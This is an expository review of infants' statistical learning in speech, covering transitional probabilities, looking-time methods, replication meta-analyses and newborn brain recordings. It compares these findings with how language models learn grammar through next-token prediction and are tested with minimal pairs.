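# Infants' sensitivity to statistical structure in speech and images, and what it implies for learning from text-trained models

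## The learning problem and how it is studied in infants and in models

Statistical learning means learning regularities from exposure alone, without reward, correction or instruction. Infants do it with speech, tones and pictures. After a few minutes of listening or watching, they react differently to sequences that fit the patterns they were exposed to than to sequences that do not. Psychologists became interested in this ability because it might explain part of how children acquire language, and since the 1990s they have debated how large that part is. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have since become a second source of evidence. They learn regularities in text by predicting what comes next, and acquire much of grammar this way.

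### Speech without gaps, grammar with little correction

Spoken English mostly has no silences between words to match the spaces in written English. Hayes and Clark (1970), in *Experiments on the segmentation of an artificial speech analogue*, pointed to sound spectrograms in which the words of a sentence run together without a break. Fluent speech also arrives at three or four syllables a second. A speaker can pause between words, but a listener must already know the words to know where those pauses could fall. Stress doesn't help a beginner much, because languages differ in where it falls and the infant would have to learn the pattern first. Parents also don't often say words one at a time, as Aslin and Saffran (2025) note in *Statistical learning*, and an infant who heard "banana" on its own could not tell whether it was one word or three.

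A correction might help a child who says "he goed", but parents rarely correct grammar outright. They do react in other ways. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, list several, including a puzzled "what?" after an unclear sentence and the reuse of the child's sentence frame ("I eat", answered by "Mommy eats too"). In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, an analysis of five children between two and four years old, adults rephrased incorrect utterances significantly more often than they repeated correct ones, and did so at similar rates for errors of sound, word form, vocabulary and syntax. So it is too strong to say that children get no correction. A rephrasing shows where the error lies, but a "what?" leaves open whether the problem is the grammar, a mispronounced word or the wrong word. Feedback on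 sentences also can't begin until the child produces them, months after infants begin to find words in speech.

### From successor counts to tone sequences

An infant does have access to the distribution of the sounds themselves from the start. Distributional information is how often elements occur and in which contexts, regardless of meaning. One example is the transitional probability from X to Y, the probability that Y comes next given X, which equals the count of XY divided by the count of X. If an infant hears the syllable *ti* 200 times, and *ger* follows it 150 times, the transitional probability from *ti* to *ger* is 0.75. These probabilities tend to be high inside a word, because the word fixes what follows, and low across a word boundary, because many different words could come next.

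Linguists used this before psychologists did. Structural linguists of the mid-twentieth century identified the units of unfamiliar languages by recording which sounds occur next to each other, and in 1955 Zellig Harris turned the practice into a procedure. Hayes and Clark work through his example, "He's clever". Harris asked speakers how many different phonemes (the distinctive sounds of a language) could follow each successive opening part of the utterance. The count was 9 after *h*, 14 after *hi*, 29 after *hiy* (his spelling of "he") and 29 again after *hiyz*, then fell to 11 and 7 at the start of "clever". A high count means that the preceding sounds hardly constrain the next one, so Harris placed boundaries where the count was high, which gave *hiy.z.klever*. The procedure separates the "'s" from "he", so it finds meaningful parts of words as well as whole words.

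Harris could question native speakers and take as much time as he liked. Hayes and Clark tested whether people could do something similar by ear, using a computer-generated language that no listener could have heard before, to rule out hidden cues. Its "phonemes" were complex tones lasting 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, some gliding and some steady, roughly analogous to consonants and vowels. Each of its four "words" was a fixed string of six or eight tones, and the words followed one another in random order, without pauses, for about 45 minutes. Adults then heard 40 pairs of sequences and chose the one in each pair that sounded more like the language. One sequence had pauses at the word boundaries, and the other had each pause two tones earlier, inside a word. Significantly more listeners scored above chance than below it, though nobody came close to a perfect score. In a second experiment, listeners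 segmented a language with 16 different tones but neither of two languages with four tones, in which each tone occurred in several combinations and so its neighbors were harder to predict.

The effect was small and took 45 minutes of listening to produce, though Aslin and Saffran later described it as a "few minutes." Hayes and Clark warned that it might not carry over to children at all, and they called for tests on children about a year old. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport ran such a test in 1996, with eight-month-olds and spoken syllables instead of tones. They adapted the name "statistical learning" from the title of a computational linguistics monograph.

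The researchers who coined the term "statistical learning" assume that the learner brings biases to the data, though the name can suggest otherwise. Any stream of sound has endlessly many statistics, and a learner who tried to track them all would never finish. Aslin and Saffran therefore insist that evolved or previously learned biases must narrow the search. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Infants who learn from statistics have such biases too, but researchers disagree about what they are and whether any are specific to language.

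### How to ask an infant a question

Infants can't tell experimenters which of two sequences sounds familiar, as adults can, so experimenters measure how long they attend to each. In a typical experiment, the infant first hears or sees the material to be learned, a phase called familiarization. The experimenter then presents two kinds of test item, one consistent with that material and one not. If infants reliably attend longer to one kind, they must have told the two apart, and if the items are well chosen, they could only have done so using something they learned during familiarization.

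For sounds, the classic method is the headturn preference procedure. The infant sits on a caregiver's lap in a quiet booth, with one light in front and another on each side. In *Use of Statistical and Acoustic Cues for Speech Segmentation*, an experiment with French-learning seven-month-olds, the caregiver and experimenter listened to music through headphones to avoid influencing the infant, and the familiarization speech played regardless of where the infant looked. During the test, the sound depends on where the infant looks. In *Prosodic Cues to Word Order*, infants first heard a familiarization stream lasting 4 minutes 32 seconds. Each test trial then began with the central light. Once the infant looked at it, it went out and a side light began to flash. When the infant turned toward the flashing light, a test item played from that side until the infant had looked away for more than two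 seconds or the trial had reached its maximum length. Researchers use the time spent looking toward the light as a measure of listening time.

Central fixation works on the same principle with a single screen in front of the infant. A sound plays while the infant looks at a picture and stops when the infant looks away. In habituation, the experimenter repeats a stimulus until the infant gets bored and looking drops to some criterion, often half its initial level, and then changes the stimulus. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* traces this method to animal research, in which a response wanes with repetition and recovers when something different appears. The recovery, called dishabituation, shows that the animal or infant noticed the difference.

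Infants do not always prefer the same thing. After habituation, they usually show a novelty preference, looking longer at what is new. But *A computational model to investigate assumptions in the headturn preference procedure* uses the example of a headturn experiment by Peter Jusczyk and Aslin in which infants showed a familiarity preference. They heard two words such as "cup" and "dog" in isolation, then listened longer to passages that contained those words. Both results show that the infants distinguished old from new, so both can count as evidence of learning.

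The most influential explanation of why infants sometimes prefer familiar stimuli and sometimes new ones comes from Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames. They proposed that infants prefer a stimulus while they are still processing it, then switch to preferring something new. The switch comes sooner with longer exposure, in older infants and with easier material. A group of infants partway through the switch may show no preference even though they have learned something, so a null result is hard to interpret. Some evidence suggests that a preference in either direction is a sign of progress. DePaolis, Keren-Portnoy and Vihman (2016), in *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words*, tested 59 ten-month-olds with words that were likely or unlikely to be familiar from home. Infants with a preference in either direction were more phonetically advanced, on independent measures,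 than infants with none.

The direction of infants' preference also depends on factors unrelated to the material. When Santolin, Garcia-Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Experience with research paradigms relates to infants' direction of preference*, reanalyzed four headturn experiments with 12-month-olds, infants who had taken part in few such studies were more likely to prefer the familiar than infants who had taken part in many. Because so many factors affect the direction, a researcher can explain nearly any direction after the fact. Sometimes researchers don't predict one at all. In *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*, for example, the experimenters had no prior expectation about direction, partly because earlier studies of rule learning had found preferences in both directions.

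This freedom makes false positives more likely. If a researcher waits to see which way the preference goes and then applies a one-sided test, which assumes a direction fixed in advance, at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of finding "learning" where there is none doubles to 10 percent. A two-sided test brings the chance back to 5 percent, but a hypothesis that either outcome would confirm is still easier to confirm than one that predicts a specific outcome. The Hunter and Ames account could in principle supply those predictions, if it held up. Because nobody had yet tested it rigorously, *ManyBabies 5*, a plan from a worldwide network of infant laboratories, set out to do so with at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months of age, varying exposure time and the complexity of the pictures.

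Recordings of brain activity don't depend on what an infant prefers. They can measure neural entrainment, which is brain activity locked to the rhythm of a stimulus. If three-syllable words play at exactly four syllables per second, with no pauses or stress, the sound itself has no rhythm slower than four beats per second. But a listener who groups the syllables into words has a unit that recurs 1.33 times per second, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up activity at that rate. Only the statistics define this slower rhythm, so activity at that rate is evidence that the brain has registered them, provided that it is weaker or absent when the same syllables come in random order. The method works even with sleeping infants, as in *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, and Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) also used it with newborns in *Statistical learning beyond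 words in human neonates*. It shows tracking only while the stream is playing, so a separate test is needed to find out what the infant remembers afterwards.

To compare experiments that measured different things, researchers convert results into effect sizes. The most common one in this field, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two conditions in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If infants listen for an average of 8 seconds to one kind of item and 7 seconds to the other, with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, the raw effect size is 1/2.5, or 0.4. With 20 infants, the correction shrinks it to about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In these studies, the sign of an effect size shows which kind of item infants preferred, so an average over many studies can be near zero either because infants learned nothing or because strong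 preferences in opposite directions canceled out.

### Next-token prediction and minimal pairs

A text-trained model, or language model, is a neural network, a program with a great many numbers that training adjusts. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Some models instead fill in missing tokens in the middle of a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, much as the next syllable does for a listener, so nobody has to label nouns or mark errors.

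Transitional probability is the simplest case of this, with a context of one element. A modern model conditions on hundreds or thousands of preceding tokens. A table of counts for contexts that long would be impossibly large, so the model has to learn patterns that carry over to contexts that were not in its training data.

Surprisal measures how badly a prediction went. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 has 0 bits. Training lowers the average surprisal. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the mean surprisal in bits, expresses the same average as a number of choices. A model with a mean surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain, on average, as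 if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is in effect a graded version of Harris's successor count, in which unlikely successors count for less.

Low perplexity does not by itself show that a model has learned grammar, because much of prediction depends on topic and stock phrases. Researchers test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs near the fence bark" and "The dogs near the fence barks". They add up the surprisal of the tokens in each sentence, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower total, which means it has the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. The benchmark BLiMP collects such pairs for many English constructions, and Zorro is a version adapted to the language that children hear.

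Like looking-time tests, the benchmarks BLiMP and Zorro measure a learner's preference between two items, which is different from what the learner produces when it speaks. Liu and colleagues trained small models on up to 10 million words of speech to children, then rewarded them for producing the kind of utterance whose structure caregivers tend to reuse. The models' own sentences became more grammatical, by an estimated 8 percentage points for models trained on 1 million words and 6 points for those trained on 10 million, but their scores on BLiMP and Zorro did not reliably improve. The benchmarks can detect improvement, since an idealized reward aimed directly at grammatical errors raised scores on both measures. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the models learned no general rule from the caregivers' reactions or learned things the benchmarks don't cover, since the benchmarks overlap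 only partly with the errors children make.

### Three questions to keep apart

Saffran (2024), in *Statistical Learning*, considers whether statistical learning can explain the complex parts of language an open question. Evidence from both infants and models is relevant, but each kind helps answer a different question.

Only experiments with infants can establish what infants can detect. But noticing a regularity in three minutes of artificial syllables does not show that an infant uses the same ability on speech at home, where words vary in length and the regularities are less consistent.

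Models are better evidence than infants of what a learner can in principle acquire from distributions. If a network that starts with no grammatical categories learns a rule of syntax from text, the text contained enough information to learn it, given the network's inductive bias. Such a result weakens the poverty of the stimulus argument, according to which children's input is too limited to single out the grammar they acquire. It does not show how children learn the rule. As the entry on computational models of language learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, many different procedures can turn the same input into the same output, so even a perfect match in behavior does not prove a shared mechanism.

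Models trained on child-scale data, here 10 to 100 million words and preferably words spoken to children, can help show what a learner can acquire from the amount and kind of language a child receives. The largest models' command of grammar doesn't answer this question, because they train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. When a child-scale model succeeds, that much language was enough for a learner of its kind. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the network or with the transcripts it trained on, which leave out the sounds, sights and conversations from which a child also learns.

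## How infants find words in continuous speech

For their 1996 experiments with eight-month-olds, Saffran, Aslin and Newport designed a stream of speech in which only the order of the syllables could reveal where one word ended and the next began. A speech synthesizer produced four made-up words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order, except that no word followed itself. The speech was a monotone at 270 syllables a minute, with no pauses or stress, so part of the stream sounded like *bidakupadotigolabubidaku*. The infants heard each word 45 times in two minutes.

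### The arithmetic of the stream

Each of the 12 syllables in this language belongs to only one word, so each occurs 45 times. *Da* always follows *bi*, so the transitional probability from *bi* to *da* is 45/45, or 1. *Ku* ends the word *bidaku*, and any of the other three words can come next, so *pa* follows *ku* only about 15 times in 45, a transitional probability of about 1/3. Throughout the language, the probability is 1 within words and about 1/3 at every boundary. A listener who placed a boundary wherever the probability dropped would correctly identify all four words.

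The first experiment tested 24 infants. After the two minutes of speech, the experimenters used the headturn procedure to compare how long the infants listened to words such as *tupiro* and to "nonwords" such as *dapiku*, which put syllables from the stream in an order the infants had never heard. Half of the infants heard a different stream of the same syllables in which *dapiku* was a word and *tupiro* was not, so a preference for certain sounds could not have produced an overall difference. The infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words and 8.85 seconds to nonwords.

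An infant can tell *tupiro* from *dapiku* just by noticing that *pi* never came right after *da*. The second experiment, with 24 other infants, used part-words, which the infants had heard. One stream contained the words *golatu* and *daropi*, so the part-word *tudaro* occurred across the word boundary whenever *daropi* followed *golatu*. The transitional probabilities in *tudaro* are 1/3 and 1, while both are 1 in a word, so a part-word differs from a word in only one transition. The infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60 seconds. Both experiments found a statistically significant novelty preference of a little under a second.

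The researchers had not committed to a prediction about which items infants would listen to longer. *Statistical Cues in Language Acquisition* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996), a conference paper on a preliminary run with 16 infants, noted that infants of this age generally prefer somewhat familiar items, but counted a preference either way as a sign of learning. Those 16 infants also listened longer to nonwords. Accepting either result makes false positives more likely, although new infants then showed a preference in the same direction in the part-word experiment, which used a harder comparison.

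Saffran and colleagues had reasons to expect some learning in infants. Adults had already picked out the words of a similar language after listening for 20 minutes, and first-graders had done so while the speech played in the background during another task. Computer programs, including a neural network by Jeffrey Elman, had also found words in text without spaces. The programs made errors, as do young children, who may take "ham and eggs" for one word.

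The experiments quickly changed how researchers explained language learning. In *Bootstrapping language*, Johnson recalls that before the mid-1990s most researchers credited children's success with language to inherited linguistic knowledge, and that about 15 years later learning from distributions had become the most widely accepted explanation. In 1996, Saffran, Aslin and Newport had suggested only that some aspects of early development might reflect innately biased statistical learning rather than innate knowledge, and they left open whether the mechanism was specific to language.

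### Transitional probability or plain frequency

In the part-word experiment, each word occurred 45 times and each part-word only about 15 times, so infants could have told them apart by how often they had heard the whole three-syllable sequence, without any sensitivity to probabilities.

Aslin, Saffran and Newport removed this difference in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998). They lengthened the stream to three minutes and made two of the four words twice as common as the other two, with 90 occurrences each instead of 45. A common word was followed by the other common word half of the time, so the part-word across that boundary occurred 45 times, as often as a rare word. The test compared the rare words with these part-words.

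| Test item | Times heard | Probability of second syllable given first | Probability of third syllable given second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, 1996 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Part-word, 1996 | about 15 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rare word, 1998 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Part-word, 1998 | 45 | 1/2 | 1 |

The infants again distinguished words from part-words and listened longer to the part-words. The frequency of the whole sequence can't explain this, but the new design made some syllables more common than others. The part-words took their syllables from the common words, so infants heard each of those syllables 90 times, twice as often as the syllables of the rare words. An infant who counted only single syllables could have told the 1998 items apart, but not the 1996 items, because every syllable in 1996 was equally common.

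Counting pairs of syllables does no better as a single explanation. In 1996 the part-words contained the rarest pair in the comparison, and in 1998 they contained the most common one, yet the infants listened longer to part-words both times. Transitional probability explains both results without assuming that the infants' preference changed direction. But Aslin and Saffran accept that infants can also use the relative frequency of syllable pairs. Johnson reports that rats appear able to use only this simpler statistic, and mentions a proposal that the difference may partly explain why rats have nothing like human language.

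### From likely sequences to words

Listening times show that infants distinguish sequences with high internal probabilities from sequences with low ones. They don't show whether infants regard the likely sequences as words. An infant might hear *tibudo* as a familiar bit of sound, like a snatch of melody, without expecting anyone to use it in a sentence or mean something by it.

In a 2001 study discussed in the review *Statistical Learning Across Development*, Saffran played eight-month-olds a continuous stream of speech, then put words and part-words from it into simple English frames ("I like my tibudo") or similar-sounding nonsense frames ("zy fike ny tibudo"). The infants' preferences depended on the frame. If they had heard *tibudo* only as a likely string of sounds, an English frame should have made no difference, so Saffran concluded that they treated it as something like a candidate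 English word.

A more direct test is whether infants can attach a meaning to the sequence. Graf Estes, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Can Infants Map Meaning to Newly Segmented Words?*, tested 28 infants aged 17 months, about twice as old as those in the segmentation experiments. The infants watched a cartoon while hearing two and a half minutes of speech in which four two-syllable words, such as *timay* and *dobu*, occurred 60 times each. Then they saw two unfamiliar objects on a screen, one at a time, each paired with a spoken label. Half of the infants heard labels that were words from the stream, and the other half heard nonwords made from the stream's syllables.

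The experimenters habituated the infants to these pairings and then sometimes swapped the labels. An infant who had learned which label went with which object should look longer after a swap. Eleven of the 14 infants with word labels looked longer, compared with 5 of the 14 with nonword labels, and the difference in looking time was significant only for the word-label group.

Those infants had heard their labels 60 times beforehand, while the nonword group had never heard theirs, so familiarity alone could have helped. Graf Estes and colleagues therefore used the frequency-balanced design from 1998 in a second experiment. Word labels and part-word labels each occurred 90 times in a stream of five and a half minutes, but the transitional probability inside the part-words was only 0.5. Another group of 28 infants learned the words as labels but not the part-words.

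Hearing the stream first helped infants learn the labels, which was otherwise difficult. In control studies without a stream, infants of this age struggled to learn these two-syllable labels when they were spoken in a monotone, but succeeded when the speaker used the lively intonation that adults use with babies. Segmenting words beforehand is therefore one of several things that can help an infant learn a new word.

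A later experiment found a less clear contrast between words and part-words. In *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words* (2012), 17-month-olds heard the speech stream in a woman's voice and the labels in a man's voice. They learned the words as labels despite the change of speaker, which suggests that they had stored something more abstract than the sound of one voice. But they also learned part-words as labels, so they had also kept some record of sequences that straddle word boundaries.

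### Tracking transitions or storing chunks

One explanation is that infants track how strongly each syllable predicts its neighbors, and hear a boundary where the prediction weakens. Another is that they store short stretches of speech as chunks without computing probabilities, strengthening a chunk whenever it recurs and forgetting the rest. Words recur as wholes more often than most accidental sequences, so infants would remember the words.

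Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter turned a chunking account into a computer model called PARSER. It takes in a few syllables at a time and stores each group as a possible unit. Repetition strengthens a unit, while time and competition from other units that share its syllables weaken it. Once a unit is strong enough, the model uses it to segment the stream, which makes further accidental chunks across its edges less likely. The output looks as if PARSER had calculated transitional probabilities, but the model only strengthens and weakens stored units.

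Both accounts predict the 1996 results. The 1998 design looks harder for chunking to explain, because the part-words were as frequent as the rare words, but competition between chunks can account for the results. Each common word occurs 90 times, and each time the model processes one as a single chunk, it weakens the part-word that shares syllables with it.

To separate the accounts, Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler tested adults with "phantom words", sequences that never occurred in the language the adults heard but whose internal transitions were as probable as those within real words. A learner who stores chunks of what it hears can't have stored a phantom word, while one who tracks transitions should find it as good as a real word. The adults did not prefer real words to phantom words, and they chose phantom words over part-words they had heard, which favors the tracking account, at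 least in adults.

Johnson notes that infants also pick up backward transitional probabilities, meaning the chance that X came before a given Y. The simplest version of tracking doesn't easily explain this, because a learner that only predicted the next syllable, as most language models predict the next token, would have no direct use for backward probabilities. Chunking can easily explain the result because a stored chunk isn't tied to one direction, but so can a tracker whose associations run both ways.

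The label experiments seem to favor stored units, since an infant needs some unit to attach the meaning to. Endress (2025) disputes that sensitivity to statistics implies stored words. He argues that statistical learning helps predict what comes next and is separate from the memory that holds words. In his computer simulations, a simple mechanism that strengthens links between syllables heard close together, without storing chunks, reproduced findings that others had taken as evidence for chunking. In his experiments, adults who had listened to a continuous stream preferred its words in a recognition test but recalled hardly any of them. Adults remembered actual items only when pauses separated the words.

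Speech to children usually comes in short stretches separated by pauses, but Endress found that statistical learning worked mainly in continuous streams like those used in experiments. If that holds for infants, laboratory streams make statistics look more useful than they are at home, where a pause already marks the edge of a word. Infants cannot take recall tests, but brain recordings from newborns offer a rough parallel. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* found that newborns tracked whole words during the stream but afterward remembered only their first syllables.

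The evidence that infants track transitions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they store words from the stream. The best evidence that they do store words is the frequency-balanced label experiment, which tested 17-month-olds who already knew how words work.

### Italian sentences and words of unequal length

Synthetic syllables in a monotone sound little like a parent's speech. In *Statistical Learning in a Natural Language by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran (2009) instead played Italian, read in the lively style adults use with babies, to infants who were learning English. The passage had 12 sentences and played three times, for a total of about two minutes. Two of the target words, *fuga* and *melo*, occurred six times in the passage, and their syllables occurred nowhere else, so the transitional probability inside each word was 6/6, or 1. *Casa* and *bici* also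 occurred six times, but their first syllables appeared in other words too, such as *capita* and *cadi* for *ca*. Those first syllables each occurred 18 times, so the transitional probability inside *casa* and *bici* was 6/18, or 1/3.

The infants could not use word frequency, and they had to cope with intonation, rhythm and dozens of other words. In the version with 32 infants, they still listened longer to the high-probability words, for 8.75 seconds against 7.71. They preferred what was familiar, whereas infants in the 1996 study preferred what was new. As in the 1998 study, the words were matched for frequency but their syllables were not, and a preference for rarer syllables would also lengthen listening to the high-probability words.

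Turnbull and Lany, in *Can British-English Learning Infants Segment Words from Italian?*, attempted a replication in Britain with 26 eight-month-olds. They registered their analysis in advance and measured looking with an automatic eye tracker instead of using headturns. The infants looked for 10.48 seconds during high-probability words and 9.80 seconds during low-probability words. This difference was in the same direction as in the original experiment, but it was less than half as large and not significant. In an exploratory analysis, infants who had looked more during the Italian passage later looked longer for the high-probability words (a correlation of 0.47) but not for the low-probability words (0.06), so the more attentive infants may have learned from the passage.

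Turnbull and Lany suggest that the eye tracker may be less sensitive to preferences, even though it measured each infant's looking more consistently than headturns had in the original experiment. Turning the head takes effort, so infants may do it only for something that interests them. They also suggest that British and American infants may hear Italian differently. With 26 infants, chance alone could explain the result.

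*Linking sounds to meanings* (2011) reports experiments in which infants heard Italian speech and were then taught words from it as names for new objects. How readily they learned a sequence as a label was again linked to the transitional probabilities inside it, so the advantage that Graf Estes and colleagues found does not depend on an artificial language.

The Italian targets all had two syllables, and the words of the 1996 stream all had three. In 2010, Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler tested whether infants could segment speech with words of different lengths. They played infants aged five and a half and eight months either a language of four two-syllable words or one with two two-syllable words and two three-syllable words. Transitional probabilities marked the word boundaries equally well in both languages, but both age groups segmented only the one with uniform word lengths. Black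 and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, list mixed word lengths among the conditions under which the original effect has failed to replicate.

Uniform word length may help because it spaces word boundaries regularly, so infants who have found one three-syllable word can guess that a boundary comes every three syllables. Casey Lew-Williams and Saffran found in 2012 that infants who had first heard isolated words of one length could segment a stream of words of that length, but not a stream of words of a different length. Expectations about length thus affect what infants extract from the same kind of statistics. Words in natural speech vary in length, but infants have other help, including short utterances and words at the beginnings and ends of utterances.

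The linguist Charles Yang pointed out a further difficulty in 2004. Many of the words that children hear in English have only one syllable. In the usual account, infants infer a word boundary where the transitional probability is lower than those on either side. In a run of one-syllable words, every transition is a boundary, but two neighboring transitions can't each be lower than the other. A learner who relied only on this comparison would miss some of the boundaries. A learner could instead use a fixed threshold, but would then have to discover where to set it.

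Few researchers now propose that infants rely on statistics alone for long. In the account Johnson describes as common, infants use transitional probabilities to find their first few words, notice what those words have in common, and then use that pattern as a faster cue. For instance, most English content words begin with a stressed syllable, and an infant who has learned this can guess that each stressed syllable starts a new word.

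This account requires infants to use statistical cues before they use stress. Thiessen and Erickson (2013), in *Discovering Words in Fluent Speech*, found that five-month-olds gave statistical cues more weight than stress and could learn a stress pattern from a set of word forms. Older infants have tended to give stress more weight. This order fits the account, but Johnson and Tyler's youngest group failed with words of mixed lengths, so it is unclear how infants would find their first words in ordinary speech, where word lengths vary.

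### How large the effect is

A single experiment with two dozen infants gives only a rough estimate of the size of an effect, so Black and Bergmann pooled the published experiments on continuous artificial speech. They screened 314 papers and kept 20, which gave 68 independent effect sizes from 1,454 infants between four and a half and eleven months old. They coded novelty preferences as positive, because researchers expected a novelty preference in most experiments after 1996, and familiarity preferences as negative.

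The two 1996 experiments had effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.38. Seventeen later conceptual replications also found an effect on average, but it was about half as large, at 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.40.

| Experiments | Number of effect sizes | Average effect (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual replications | 17 | 0.21 |
| Replications with synthetic speech | 11 | 0.32 |
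| Replications with a human voice | 6 | 0.02 |
| All experiments | 68 | 0.09 (not significant) |

The typical experiment in this collection tested 22 infants, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.21. Suppose that infants listen longer to part-words by an average of 0.21 standard deviations of their difference scores. The average of 22 such scores has a standard error of 1/√22, which is also about 0.21. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a result about 2.08 standard errors from zero, or 0.44. The sample average would have to be about twice the true effect to reach significance, and Black and Bergmann put the chance of that at 16 percent. A laboratory would need 180 infants to raise that chance to 80 percent, or 142 if it could predict the direction of the effect.

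Low power also distorts significant results. With 22 infants and a true effect of 0.21, every significant result in the expected direction is at least double the true effect, so the effect should shrink when initial significant results are replicated, much as it did here. Failed replications are equally hard to interpret, because even if the true effect were 0.40, as in 1996, 58 percent of attempts with 22 infants would fail to reach significance.

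The gap between synthetic and human voices was significant both in the replications and in the full collection, where the averages were 0.23 and −0.05. All of these experiments used invented languages, so "natural" here means a person reading nonsense words, not the Italian passages. Black and Bergmann think it unlikely that the near-zero average means infants learned nothing from a human voice, because an earlier meta-analysis of infants finding words in natural speech found an effect of 0.22 toward familiarity. A human voice is acoustically more complex than a synthesizer, so some infants may still have preferred the familiar at test, canceling out the novelty preferences of others. The estimate from the six replications with a human voice is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.41 that includes the average for synthetic speech.

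Another problem with the average over all 68 samples is that in 16 of them, experimenters set another cue, such as stress or duration, against the transitional probabilities to see which one infants would follow. Suppose that stress falls on the second syllable of each statistical word. An infant who takes stress to mark the beginning of a word will group the stream into part-words, so the statistical words will sound new. The infant's novelty preference then counts as a negative effect in the meta-analysis, even though the infant has segmented the stream and shows a clear preference.

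However, cue conflict does not by itself explain the low average. Black and Bergmann found no reliable difference between samples with conflicting cues, agreeing cues and no added cues, even when they looked only at stress. They also did not find the shift in preference with age expected under Hunter and Ames's account. The samples differ from one another far more than they would by chance, and apart from the type of voice, the factors that researchers thought important explain little of this variation.

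Even 0.21 could be too high if failed studies went unpublished. Black and Bergmann found no clear sign of publication bias, but they had little data for checking the replications. One check uses the distribution of significant p-values, which should cluster near zero if an effect is real and be flat if it is not. The replications had only six such values, and their distribution was flat. The whole collection had 34, and these did indicate a real effect.

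In *Statistical Learning of Language*, Isbilen and Christiansen (2022) analysed 25 years of experiments on infants, children and adults, including experiments on regularities beyond word boundaries. They found robust learning in infants with syllables, words and other spoken material, and larger effects where several cues were present. They also found significant publication bias. Because their analysis covers more than infant word segmentation, it can't be used to determine how much to lower the figure of 0.21, but the bias makes a downward correction more plausible than an upward one.

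Isbilen and Christiansen also tested whether longer exposure or stronger transitional probabilities increase learning, as nearly every theory in the field assumes. The data were too weak to tell, partly because most experimenters had used a narrow range of simple languages with similar probabilities. The evidence from adults is no stronger, even though adults are much easier to recruit. When Ricketts and Hartshorne (2022) pooled those experiments in *Evaluating unsupervised word segmentation in adults*, most of the confidence intervals were very wide.

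Black and Bergmann's collection of experiments has grown since 2017. Its entry in the public database MetaLab, *Statistical word segmentation*, lists 103 experiments from 31 papers, with 1,546 infants. Few laboratories could test 180 infants for one experiment, so Black and Bergmann recommend collaborations between laboratories, along with better behavioral methods and brain recordings.

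## Brain recordings of speech learning from birth

Brain recordings work from the first days of life and can track learning as it happens, whereas looking-time experiments need infants who are awake and can control where they look.

Recordings can also help distinguish detecting, segmenting and remembering, which a difference in listening time doesn't separate. An infant who detects a regularity responds differently to likely and unlikely transitions. An infant who segments the stream groups the syllables into units, each with a beginning and an end. An infant who remembers a word can recognize it after the stream has stopped. Endress's simulations without stored chunks suggest that detecting doesn't require the other two. Endress and Johnson (2023) also argue this in *Hebbian, correlational learning provides a memory-less mechanism for Statistical Learning*.

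In adults, these abilities seem to depend on partly different brain areas. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* describes a study in which Henin and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 23 adult patients listening to a stream of made-up words. Some sites, including part of the temporal lobe, responded to transitional probabilities. Others responded to whether a syllable came first, second or third in its word, and sites in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, responded to particular words. The hippocampus and the frontal lobes mature slowly, so newborns might detect regularities well before they can remember words.

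### Responses to the first syllable

*Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* (Teinonen, Fellman and colleagues, 2009) reports the earliest of these newborn experiments. The researchers played an hour of syllables to 30 sleeping newborns, 29 of whom were at most two days old. The syllables formed ten three-syllable words in random order. A silence of 0.2 seconds followed every syllable, so the pauses did not mark where words began. The transitional probability between syllables was 1 within words and 1/9 across word boundaries.

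An event-related potential is the average of many short stretches of brain recording, each beginning at the same kind of event, here the start of a syllable. Averaging cancels out activity unrelated to the event. About a third of a second after a syllable began, the first syllables of words produced a larger negative voltage than other syllables. In the first group of 15 newborns, first syllables differed from both second and third syllables. For the second group, the researchers moved the last syllable of each word to the front, so that the sounds of particular syllables could not explain the effect. First syllables again differed from third syllables, but not significantly from second ones.

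The statistics make this evidence look stronger than it is. Teinonen and colleagues searched the half second after each onset for the time window with the clearest difference, then reported the test for that window. They required the difference to hold in four consecutive windows, but these overlapped heavily, and the result for the second group was only just significant. They also left open whether the brain responds to any unpredictable syllable, which would be detection, or to the start of a word it has already learned.

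Entrainment at the word rate has the same ambiguity. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* tested 31 newborns with a stream of four three-syllable words. Activity at the word rate appeared after about two minutes, roughly as long as the eight-month-olds in the 1996 study listened, though the timing is approximate because each measurement covered two minutes of recording. But an unpredictable syllable also arrives once per word, so a newborn who was only surprised by every third syllable could produce the same rhythm as one who had grouped the syllables into words.

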